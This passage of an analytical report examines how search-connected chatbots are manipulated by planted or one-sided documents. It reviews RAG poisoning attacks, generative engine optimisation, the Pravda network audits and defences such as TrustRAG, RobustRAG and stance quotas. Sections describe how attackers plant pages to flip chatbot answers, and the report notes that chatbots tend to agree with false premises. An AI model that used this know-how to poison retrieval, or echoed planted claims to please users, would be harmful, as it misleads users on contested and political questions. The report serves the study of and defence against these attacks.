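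In the same test, FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG raised the share of negative answers to at most 10 percent. The test measured sentiment, which is a poor substitute for stance, so both attacks may still have moved opinions. An answer that supports a higher minimum wage by describing poverty among workers could count as negative, and so could one that opposes it by describing job losses. Hu and colleagues had trained their attack to produce negative-sounding answers, while the two older attacks try to make a model take a side.

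The table compares the four attacks. The researchers controlled the index in each case, so the results don't reflect how hard it is to get a page near the top of a commercial search engine's rankings.

| Attack | Models that wrote the answers | Documents planted or altered | Documents read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 5 per question, among 2.7–8.8 million | 5 | Chosen wrong answer to 88–99% of questions |
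| FlippedRAG, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B, Mixtral 8x7B | 3–10 per topic, among about 500,000 | 3 | Answer moved towards the attacker's side on 30–57% of topics |
| Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 5 per topic | 3 | Net change of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| Confundo, Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B | 1 per question | 3 | Negative answers rose from 6% to 60% with Qwen3 |

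All the opinion results come from small or fairly old open models. Confundo's attack on factual questions also worked against Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its opinion test covered only the two 8B models.

### Which publishers AI search cites

On the open web, an attacker's chance of changing a chatbot's answer depends on which sites the chatbot draws on and who can publish there. To examine this, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the positions of five American and eight Japanese political parties. In May 2026, they asked each model, with web search, 33 questions per party under three user profiles, which produced 3,861 answers.

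The researchers sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Open platforms and self-owned websites have a low barrier, because nobody has to approve a post. News outlets and companies have a medium barrier, and universities and governments have a high one. They counted the party's own sites and those of rival parties separately.

GPT-5 took 67 percent of its citations about American parties and 83 percent of those about Japanese parties from the parties' own sites, and at most 0.1 percent from low-barrier sites. Claude relied more on news outlets and companies, which supplied 59 percent of its American citations and 37 percent of its Japanese ones. Gemini was the most exposed, taking 13 percent of its American citations and 17 percent of its Japanese ones from low-barrier sites. Those sites supplied only about 10 percent of the cited text in its Japanese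 answers, so they influenced the wording less than their share of citations suggests.

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are easier targets than opposition parties. For questions about the Republicans, the party's own sites supplied about 1 percent of Claude's and Gemini's citations and 10 percent of GPT-5's. For the American opposition parties, the figures were 21 percent for Claude, 20 percent for Gemini and 87 percent for GPT-5.

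But three of the four opposition parties were the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party. Small parties get less news coverage, so a search about them is more likely to lead to their own websites. Party size may therefore explain the gap better than being in government does. A low share of party sites also doesn't always make an attack easier. News outlets and companies supplied only 22 percent of GPT-5's citations about the Republicans, and low-barrier sites supplied almost none. About two thirds must therefore have come from government, academic or rival-party sites, and an outsider would find it hard to plant documents on most of those.

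The user's politics had almost no effect on the kinds of site cited, so a conservative and a progressive user would be about equally exposed to a planted page. Similarly, the user's beliefs made little difference in Vykopal and colleagues' test.

The researchers did not plant any documents, so their results show where an attacker could publish but not whether a new page would be retrieved or relied on. They also asked about parties' positions, for which a party's own website is an obvious source. No website has the same authority on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so GPT-5's reliance on official sites may not extend to such questions. An outsider would struggle to alter a party's website, but the party chooses what to publish and what to leave out.

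### Optimised pages and live tests

Website owners already have a commercial reason to influence AI answers. Many have long used search engine optimisation to climb Google's rankings, and Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) presents *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) as its successor. Aggarwal and colleagues' method tries to give a page a larger place in the answer, but only if the search has already found that page. It could help misleading pages as well as accurate ones.

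Content farms, which publish large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising revenue, now use GEO too. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests to pages of low-quality AI-written text rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Ad requests measure how much advertising the pages try to load, not how often chatbots cite the pages or how often the pages change an answer.

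*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports more direct evidence from a live test. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly did not appear in answers. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) also reports research in which manipulated public web content influenced AI answers.

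An invented concept is the most extreme kind of data void. No other page can displace the planted one in the results or contradict its claim, so both *r* and *g* are likely to be high. Much-discussed subjects such as the minimum wage should be harder to influence, which is consistent with most of the other posts having failed. The danger is greater for new rumours, local disputes and newly coined phrases such as "engineered famine".

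Political operators such as the Pravda network also publish on the open web. A chatbot that cites one of their pages might have given the same answer without it, so the citation alone doesn't show that the page changed the answer.

By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. One likely difficulty is that a post written to manipulate a chatbot can look just like an ordinary person's opinion.

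### Poisoning the index or the training data

An attacker could instead try to bias the model through its training data. Writing the texts takes little work in either case. Zou and colleagues needed one to three calls to GPT-4, on average, for each text they planted. For an attack on the index, the main difficulty is getting a search engine to rank the page. To influence training, the attacker has to publish enough text to outweigh other writing on the subject and get it past the developer's filters. Neither Souly and colleagues' 250 documents nor Waight and colleagues' 6,400 articles show how much text an outsider would need to change a commercial model's opinions.

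Index poisoning is also faster than poisoning training data. The invented concept appeared in chatbots' answers within a week, whereas text meant for training cannot affect answers until a developer trains a model on it and releases that model.

A planted page affects only the questions that lead a search to it, but for those questions it can affect every chatbot that uses the same search engine, whichever company made the model. Chen and colleagues report that their attack did not harm answers on other subjects, which makes it less likely to be noticed. A slant trained into a model can appear in answers to many differently worded questions, even when search is off. Other developers' models may also inherit the slant if they are built on that model.

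Planted pages are easier to inspect than training data because they are public and chatbots often link to them, but they can be hard to recognise. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a spam filter that flagged 2 percent of ordinary documents caught 89 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts but only 9 percent of FlippedRAG's, which were existing documents with small changes. A true but one-sided article might contain nothing such a filter would detect.

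Text planted in training data is even harder to find, because outsiders can rarely see the data and the text may come from sites with no obvious link to its author.

The largest difference is how easily a developer can undo the damage. A search provider can block a bad domain as soon as someone identifies it, and later answers no longer draw on it. The operator of a private index can delete a planted file just as quickly, and neither has to change the model. But the attacker may move to new sites. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite a report that the Russian operation Doppelgänger created more than 700 fake news sites modelled on real outlets.

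To correct a trained slant, the developer has to retrain the model or tune it further, and then check that the correction holds for different wordings and languages. Even then, Tam argues, the tuning may have hidden the slant without erasing it. The developer also can't correct copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

A planted page can reach a model through both search results and training data, because crawlers collect many of the same public pages that search engines index. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, from a study of poisoned training sets, that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. Blocking a site from search results doesn't remove its pages from archives such as Common Crawl, so developers have to filter them out separately before training the next model.

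## What audits of search-connected chatbots have found

Auditors of public chatbots ask about a claim they know to be false and classify the reply. This tests the search engine's ranking, the model and the company's safeguards together, whereas poisoning experiments measure the effect of a planted page in an index the researchers control. Auditors usually can't see which pages the chatbot read. Across these audits, 3 to 35 percent of answers repeat the false claim, and much of that range comes from differences in how auditors word their questions and classify the replies.

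### The Pravda network and the 33 percent

The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, which started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspected that the articles were really meant for AI models and called the tactic LLM grooming.

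NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, with three prompts for each claim. One was a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one imitated a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent debunked it and 18.22 percent did neither.

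NewsGuard's audit doesn't support its further claim that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The chatbots cited 92 different Pravda articles, in 56 of the 450 answers. Of the about 151 answers that repeated a false claim, at least 95 had no link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so a missing link doesn't rule out Pravda's influence. But the 33 percent measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had spread, which they could have picked up elsewhere.

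### A second audit finds 5 percent

On 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the ordinary web interfaces. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

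Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 percent. Four of those answers used the links to support a false claim, ten presented the reports as conflicting, and most of the rest called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation outlets. Only one explicitly warned that Pravda was a disinformation site.

Three of the 13 questions covered widely debunked claims, such as whether American laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine, and none of the three produced a Pravda link. All 34 links came from five narrower questions, including whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

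The sample of 416 answers is smaller than it looks, because it consists of 52 question-and-chatbot pairings run eight times each, and the repeats mostly agreed. On three questions, for example, Copilot cited Pravda all eight times.

The false answers and the Pravda links also came mostly from different chatbots. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Data voids are a good explanation for Copilot's links, but the audit offers little evidence about why Gemini endorsed the claims. Gemini may have read pages that it didn't cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, analysed about 14,000 real conversations with search-enabled models and found that Gemini gave no clickable source in 92 percent of its answers. Alyukov and colleagues had asked for links, though, which should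 have made omissions less common.

### Where the gap comes from

The wording of the questions probably accounts for most of the difference. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false claim was true or tried to get the chatbot to produce it, while Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and required a "yes" or "no". If NewsGuard's neutral questions had also produced false answers 5 percent of the time, a rate of about 48 percent on the other prompts would produce its overall rate.

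When NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of its ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. The app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues list this among the prompts they took from NewsGuard, but they asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The change removes the false premise, which is the part most likely to mislead a chatbot that tends to agree with users. Vykopal and colleagues found that a believer's wording barely changed which sources chatbots cited, but they didn't measure whether it changed the answers.

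The two teams also classified answers differently. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as supporting a claim only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of grouping claims that a chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. That criticism is slightly overstated, because NewsGuard's rules classify an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation as a debunk. The disputed answers are those that repeat a claim and add that nobody has confirmed it.

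In Alyukov and colleagues' data, 20 of the answers with Pravda links mentioned conflicting reports or an unverified claim. Counting all 20 as false would raise the rate from 5 to about 10 percent, still far below 33 percent. Counting cautious answers without Pravda links as false could raise it further.

The choice of chatbots seems to matter less. NewsGuard withheld each chatbot's scores in March 2025 but published them for an August audit of different claims. Anna Desmarais's *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* lists false-claim rates from 10 percent for Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's Pi. Alyukov and colleagues tested neither Pi nor Perplexity, the two worst performers in that audit. Leaving both out would have lowered NewsGuard's August average only from 35 to about 31 percent.

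In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard responds to critics by calling the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug". It argues that some users want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe and that propagandists use chatbots to write. This is a fair reason to test such prompts, but not to average them with neutral ones, because whether a chatbot will help a propagandist is a separate question from what it tells a curious reader.

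NewsGuard responds to the complaint that others can't reproduce its results by saying that chatbots change and that new reporting gradually corrects a false story. NewsGuard's own report had publicised corrections of several of the claims by the time of the April test. UTS (2025) found in an informal retest in November 2025 that ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims and linked to fact-checkers. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* reported that NewsGuard had refused to give journalists its prompts. NewsGuard says it has given researchers newer claims and prompts on request. It also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures.

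### Data voids and grooming together

The same answer can result from both a data void, which is a condition of the web, and grooming, which is something a publisher does. NewsGuard's own staff have blamed voids. In *AI and Data Voids*, McKenzie Sadeghi (2025) describes a false story that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike. Almost nothing else online mentioned the name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

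Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links on all kinds of questions. That prediction is reasonable if the network influences chatbots through their training data. If it influences them through search, its pages should appear mainly where no better sources are available, which is what the audit found. The result is therefore stronger evidence against broad influence through training than against influence through search.

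Their argument about intent is stronger. The network mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the same events, so it doesn't seem to target voids. They accept that some campaigns may do so.

In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead. A data void would produce this result, because a chatbot that can't use one page will use the next one available. Other tests that Sadeghi cites found chatbots especially prone to citing Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, which have fewer reliable pages on a given story. Alyukov and colleagues asked questions only in English, so their audit may understate the problem in other languages.

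Attention can also make the Pravda network easier to find. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documented links on Wikipedia to Pravda sites. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that audits algorithms, has warned that even articles exposing the network link to it, and that search engines may treat those links as signs of importance.

### Fewer refusals, more false answers

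NewsGuard also runs a regular audit that tests ten new false claims each time, using the same three kinds of prompt. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table adds June 2025, from NewsGuard (2025), and July 2025, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). All figures are percentages of answers.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no real response | Debunked the claim |
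|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

NewsGuard attributes the rise from 18 to 35 percent to live search. Chatbots that once cited their training cutoff or declined to comment now search the web, which has many unreliable pages, and answer every time.

NewsGuard (2025) announced in the subtitle of its press release that the average fail rate had doubled. This refers to false answers, which rose from 18 to 35 percent. By NewsGuard's broader definition, which also counts refusals as failures, the rate fell from 49 to 35 percent. Refusals fell by 31 points. False answers gained 17 of those points and debunks gained 14, which raised the share of correct answers from 51 to 65 percent. Whether users are better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Among the questions that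 chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, a decline in accuracy but much less than a doubling.

The comparison is poor evidence that search caused this. The claims, the models and the safeguards all changed over the year, and NewsGuard didn't run the same questions with search switched off. The rate also rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as it rose over the whole year. With only ten claims in each audit, a few hard ones can move the average a lot.

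Individual chatbots don't follow the pattern closely either. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Newly acquired search can't explain that decline, because Perplexity had searched the web since its launch. Claude gained web search in March 2025 and still repeated the smallest share of false claims that August. Mistral's chatbot repeated 37 percent of the claims in both years.

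By January 2026, the rate was a little over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Search can lead a chatbot to repeat a new rumour it would otherwise have declined to discuss, because once it has found a page about the rumour, it has no obvious reason to refuse. The NewsGuard figures are consistent with this, but they don't establish that the same models would have been more accurate without search.

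### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot's failure rate is more informative when compared with a search engine's, because people who don't ask a chatbot about a rumour may well look it up on Google. NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026, in the test where chatbots corrected about three quarters of the false stories. NewsGuard supplied 15 stories that had first appeared since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one, both in English, but no malign prompt. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

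NPR judged each AI answer on three points:

- whether it began by answering correctly or challenging the false premise
- whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point
- whether it reached the right conclusion

An answer that met all three criteria was a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and anything else was "muddled". For the comparison with search engines, NPR used only answers that did not challenge the story at all.

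After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI summary rejected the premise.

The chatbots did better than the search engines, even though state-controlled and state-aligned sites appeared in their citations about as often as in the search results. Their advantage therefore probably came from how they used what they found. The stories were recent, which makes it less likely that the models had learned the answers in training. Bad sources may still have done some harm, since Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. But this is only a correlation, and a lack of reliable coverage of a story could cause both the bad citation and the wrong answer.

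The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories but did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries were usually right, most of Bing's failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 cases.

How an audit codes caveats can change its results, as one answer from Meta AI shows. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. Pro-Russian sites had spread a fake video with the magazine's logo. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation. NewsGuard counts a falsehood with a caveat as misinformation. NPR credits such answers with some useful information but doesn't count them as debunks.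 Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that a caveat is better than nothing but doubted its value after several paragraphs of disinformation.

Google objected to the method, arguing that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Microsoft replied that its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources, but this is a weak defence when the search results are the problem. The failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary, and Google has also updated some responses. Repeating the test with the same questions may therefore show an improvement that doesn't extend to other questions.

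### When reliable coverage is scarce

The chatbot failures NPR reported fit Wack's finding that accuracy falls when reliable sources are scarce. Wack also audited some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates, but did not compare the chatbots with search engines.

A single fact-check may help models reject a false story. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports an audit of four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81 percent of 2,268 answers, repeated it in 3 percent, and were unclear in 16 percent. They rejected 93 percent of the stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76 percent of the others. The models tended to use the vocabulary of corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that they had learned from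 those corrections in training. But fact-checkers usually choose prominent stories, which probably attract other accurate reporting too, so the 17-point gap may overstate the effect of the fact-checks alone.

A story can also have good coverage that a chatbot can't read. The American think tank FDD (2026) points out that many major Western outlets put their articles behind paywalls and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media leave theirs open. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, reports that AI systems' answers were less factual and less consistent between languages when the systems retrieved such articles, especially ones from outlets aimed at foreign readers.

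In late April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude, which had done well in NewsGuard's earlier audits. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* that Claude repeated 15 percent of Russian false claims when the prompts imitated typical users, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4 percent of answers to similar prompts. They call this a sharp increase, but the 15 percent represents only three of 20 answers. Across the Russian and Iranian claims, Claude gave false answers to 7 of 40 typical prompts and 2 of 20 malign ones, so malign prompts don't always raise the rate.

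In one of those answers, Claude wrongly confirmed that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda page that supported the claim and an article from the Russian state outlet RT that gave a total of 45 deaths, which was accurate at the time. Counting links to state media would not distinguish the Pravda page from the RT article, which Claude misreported.

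A July 2026 report by the British think tank Demos concerns the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a publisher under EU and US sanctions. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it. According to Estelle Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and tested five models on them in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

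The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52 percent of answers. In 16.6 percent, they endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9 percent, they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Adding the last two figures would exaggerate the problem, because an answer can omit the sanctions without accepting the claims.

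OpenAI objected that Demos had used GPT-4.1 mini, a retired model available only to developers, rather than ChatGPT. Mistral said Demos had tested its raw model rather than its finished product, which has extra reasoning built in. Both are fair objections to applying the rates to public chatbots. The claims also came from one obscure publisher's articles, and a search may find few other pages about stories this strange.

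### From test prompts to ordinary questions

None of these rates is the chance that an ordinary answer contains propaganda. That chance also depends on how often people ask about such claims:

share of all answers affected = share of questions about such claims × rate of false answers to them

If, for illustration, one question in a thousand concerned a claim of this kind, NewsGuard's 33 percent would mean about one affected answer in 3,000, and Alyukov and colleagues' 5 percent would mean one in 20,000. AI companies have the data to estimate the real share, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish it in aggregate. Even if the average is low, exposure could be much higher among people following a war or in languages with little reliable news.

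Search may also play a smaller part in ordinary use than in the audits. In the conversations that Strauss and colleagues examined, Gemini explicitly fetched no web pages for 34 percent of its answers, and GPT-4o fetched none for 24 percent, even though search was available.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May 2026 study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error. So at least 54 percent failed only on bias or sources, which are harder to score objectively than factual errors.

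The 36 percent is also a rate per answer, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If an answer makes 20 factual statements and errors are independent, an error rate of 2.2 percent per statement would produce a 36 percent rate per answer. An answer that gets a minor date wrong also counts the same as one that gives the wrong idea of who won.

Adversarial prompts are better for comparing systems on the same questions, as NPR did, than for estimating everyday risk. By that comparison, the AI summaries need more attention than the chatbots. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of Americans get news from chatbots, while 60 percent read AI summaries of search results.

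## Defences and what each one protects

The audits tested chatbots with all their safeguards in place, so they can't show what any one safeguard contributes. Researchers usually test defences separately, on questions where they know which documents an attacker planted. A defence can act on the index, on the retrieved documents or on the model. A defence that stops false claims may not help when the retrieved articles are accurate but all favour the same side.

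### Blocking sites and filling gaps

The operator of a search system can quickly remove a site from the index or lower its ranking, but only after someone has identified it as a problem. The chatbots that stopped citing the Pravda network, for example, went on to cite other propaganda sites.

A provenance check tests whether a document really comes from the source it names. It could have exposed the false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, because *Le Point* had published no such report. But a misleading article that a state news agency actually published would pass. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also lists choosing sources with the risk of poisoning in mind and removing hidden instructions from web pages.

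Blocking can't help when no reliable page exists. Someone has to fill the data void by publishing one, and the retriever then has to find it. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) examines "blind spots", subjects that a retriever can't reach because of where their numerical representations lie. The model gets no signal that it has missed anything, so it falls back on its training. On a contested question, the user would get the lean the model learned in training and might assume that it came from the search. The paper proposes repairing the index before anyone asks a question.

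### Removing documents that look alike

Texts planted for the same question tend to resemble each other, because the attacker writes them all to match one query and support one answer. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to filter the retrieved documents. It divides them into two groups by their numerical representations and discards a tightly clustered group if its members also share a lot of wording. The wording check is meant to prevent the system from discarding legitimate documents when the attacker has planted only one text.

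TrustRAG is closer to a search for groups of similar documents, although *Factual Yet One-Sided* describes it as a search for documents that deviate from the main groups. GRADA, another defence that the paper describes, penalises isolated documents and promotes those that resemble many others. Several similar planted texts might therefore get past GRADA, while a single one can get through TrustRAG's filter.

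TrustRAG's second stage deals with what the filter misses. The model writes down information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining documents and discards material that seems malicious or irrelevant. It then answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. With one planted text among the retrieved documents, the undefended system answered 26 percent of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 73 percent. With the filter alone, it answered 43 percent correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 50 percent. With both stages, these figures were 82 and 9 percent. The fully defended system took about twice as long as the undefended one.

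When all the retrieved documents were planted, the full defence still scored 83 percent, so the correct answers must have come from the model's memory. The same model scored only 70 percent when it answered without documents, perhaps because the defence has it write out what it knows first.

TrustRAG therefore protects answers that the model already knows. If the trained prior is slanted, the second stage might discard an article that would correct it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this case. New rumours are also a problem because the model has no memory to check them against. Tan, Zheng and colleagues warn in *PRA-RAG* that existing defences are unreliable when a model knows little about the retrieved content.

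### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method that limits how much any one document can affect the answer. The model answers from each document separately, and RobustRAG then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a system retrieves ten documents on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Seven lead the model to answer "yes", two lead it to answer "no", and one doesn't address the question. An attacker who can change two documents does the most damage by turning two "yes" votes into "no" votes. Each change takes a vote from the majority and gives one to the minority, so the lead falls by two:

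lead after the attack = (7 − 2) − 2 × 2 = 1

The vote is now 5 to 4, and the answer is still "yes". A third changed document would reverse it.

This calculation holds whether or not "yes" is correct, so voting protects the majority answer in the search results even when that majority is unfair. If the seven documents were reprints of one press release and the two were independent studies, voting would protect the press release's answer. It would also protect the majority answer in an index dominated by state media. If an attacker had already planted the seven, changing two of them back wouldn't be enough to restore the honest answer.

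Written answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues count how many of the separate replies contain each keyword, then have the model answer from the most frequent ones. For longer answers, they add up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when given each document separately. If no token has a clear lead, the system uses the one the model would choose without documents. Documents on a contested question may often disagree, which would give what the model learned in training more influence over the answer.

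The main advantage of this approach is its guarantee. With ten Google results per question, one of them malicious, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct on 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions, whatever the attacker wrote. For short written answers, the figure was 26 to 38 percent. In tests with actual attacks, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 15 percent of replies, compared with 37 to 100 percent without the defence. The guarantee disappears when half the documents are malicious.

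Xiang and colleagues report that their system takes 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary one. Zhou and colleagues found that the keyword version takes 11 to 12 times as long, with 11 model calls per question. Running the separate calls in parallel may explain some of the difference.

RobustRAG also gives equal weight to a careful study and an anonymous post. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) addresses this by giving more influence to documents with higher search ranks or reliability scores. It keeps a provable guarantee, but slanted scores would make the answers slanted too.

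### True documents that all argue one side

None of these defences deals directly with *stance poisoning*, in which an attacker plants documents that are true but argue only one side. For example, an attacker could add seven accurate articles about businesses that cut jobs after a minimum-wage rise and none about workers whose pay went up. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because the articles mislead only by what they leave out.

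*Factual Yet One-Sided* tests an attack of this kind and a defence. The researchers used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and an index of 51,898 documents. For each topic, they added two, four, five or seven model-written documents based on arguments from ProCon. They added only supporting documents to one version of the index and only opposing documents to another. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and found that the sources supported every checkable claim.

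Seven planted documents made up an average of 18.9 percent of the ProCon documents on a topic. All 294 documents planted for one side, seven on each of the 42 topics, made up only about 0.6 percent of the whole index. Seven articles would be a much smaller share of the relevant pages on the open web, where a well-known controversy has far more than a few dozen.

A separate model labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average:

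stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all valid answers

Refusals and blocked answers don't count as valid. With the most supporting documents planted, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.373, meaning supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 78 out of 209. With the most opposing documents, it scored −0.325. On the clean index, it scored +0.043. Even at the lowest dose, an average of 6.4 percent of a topic's documents, it scored +0.115 with supporting documents and −0.129 with opposing ones.

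Four other models took the same test at the 18.9 percent level. With supporting documents planted, their scores ranged from +0.318 for Gemma 4 31B to +0.495 for Llama 4 Maverick. With opposing documents, they ranged from −0.095 for Gemma to −0.424 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper gives no clean-index scores for these four models, but each model's score differed by at least 0.41 between supporting and opposing documents, so the documents clearly affected the scores. The prompt's instructions to use only the documents and not to call them insufficient probably increased the effect.

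TrustRAG's filter might not catch these documents, because they were only slightly more alike than ordinary ProCon articles and none were near-duplicates. The researchers didn't test the filter on them. They also didn't run RobustRAG, which would presumably favour whichever side had more documents.

### Two for, two against, one neutral

The paper's defence limits the number of documents from each side, without trying to identify the planted ones. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then gives the model the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. If the top 20 contain too few documents in a category, the system searches down to the fiftieth result. It also briefly warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

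The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's stance scores at the two highest levels of poisoning.

| Planted documents | Share of topic's documents | No defence | Warning only | Quota only | Quota and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
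| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the full defence's effect came from the quota. A warning can't supply arguments that the search has left out, and it had little effect against opposing documents. Across all four levels and both directions, the full defence moved the score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350. The two reductions at the lowest level weren't statistically significant.

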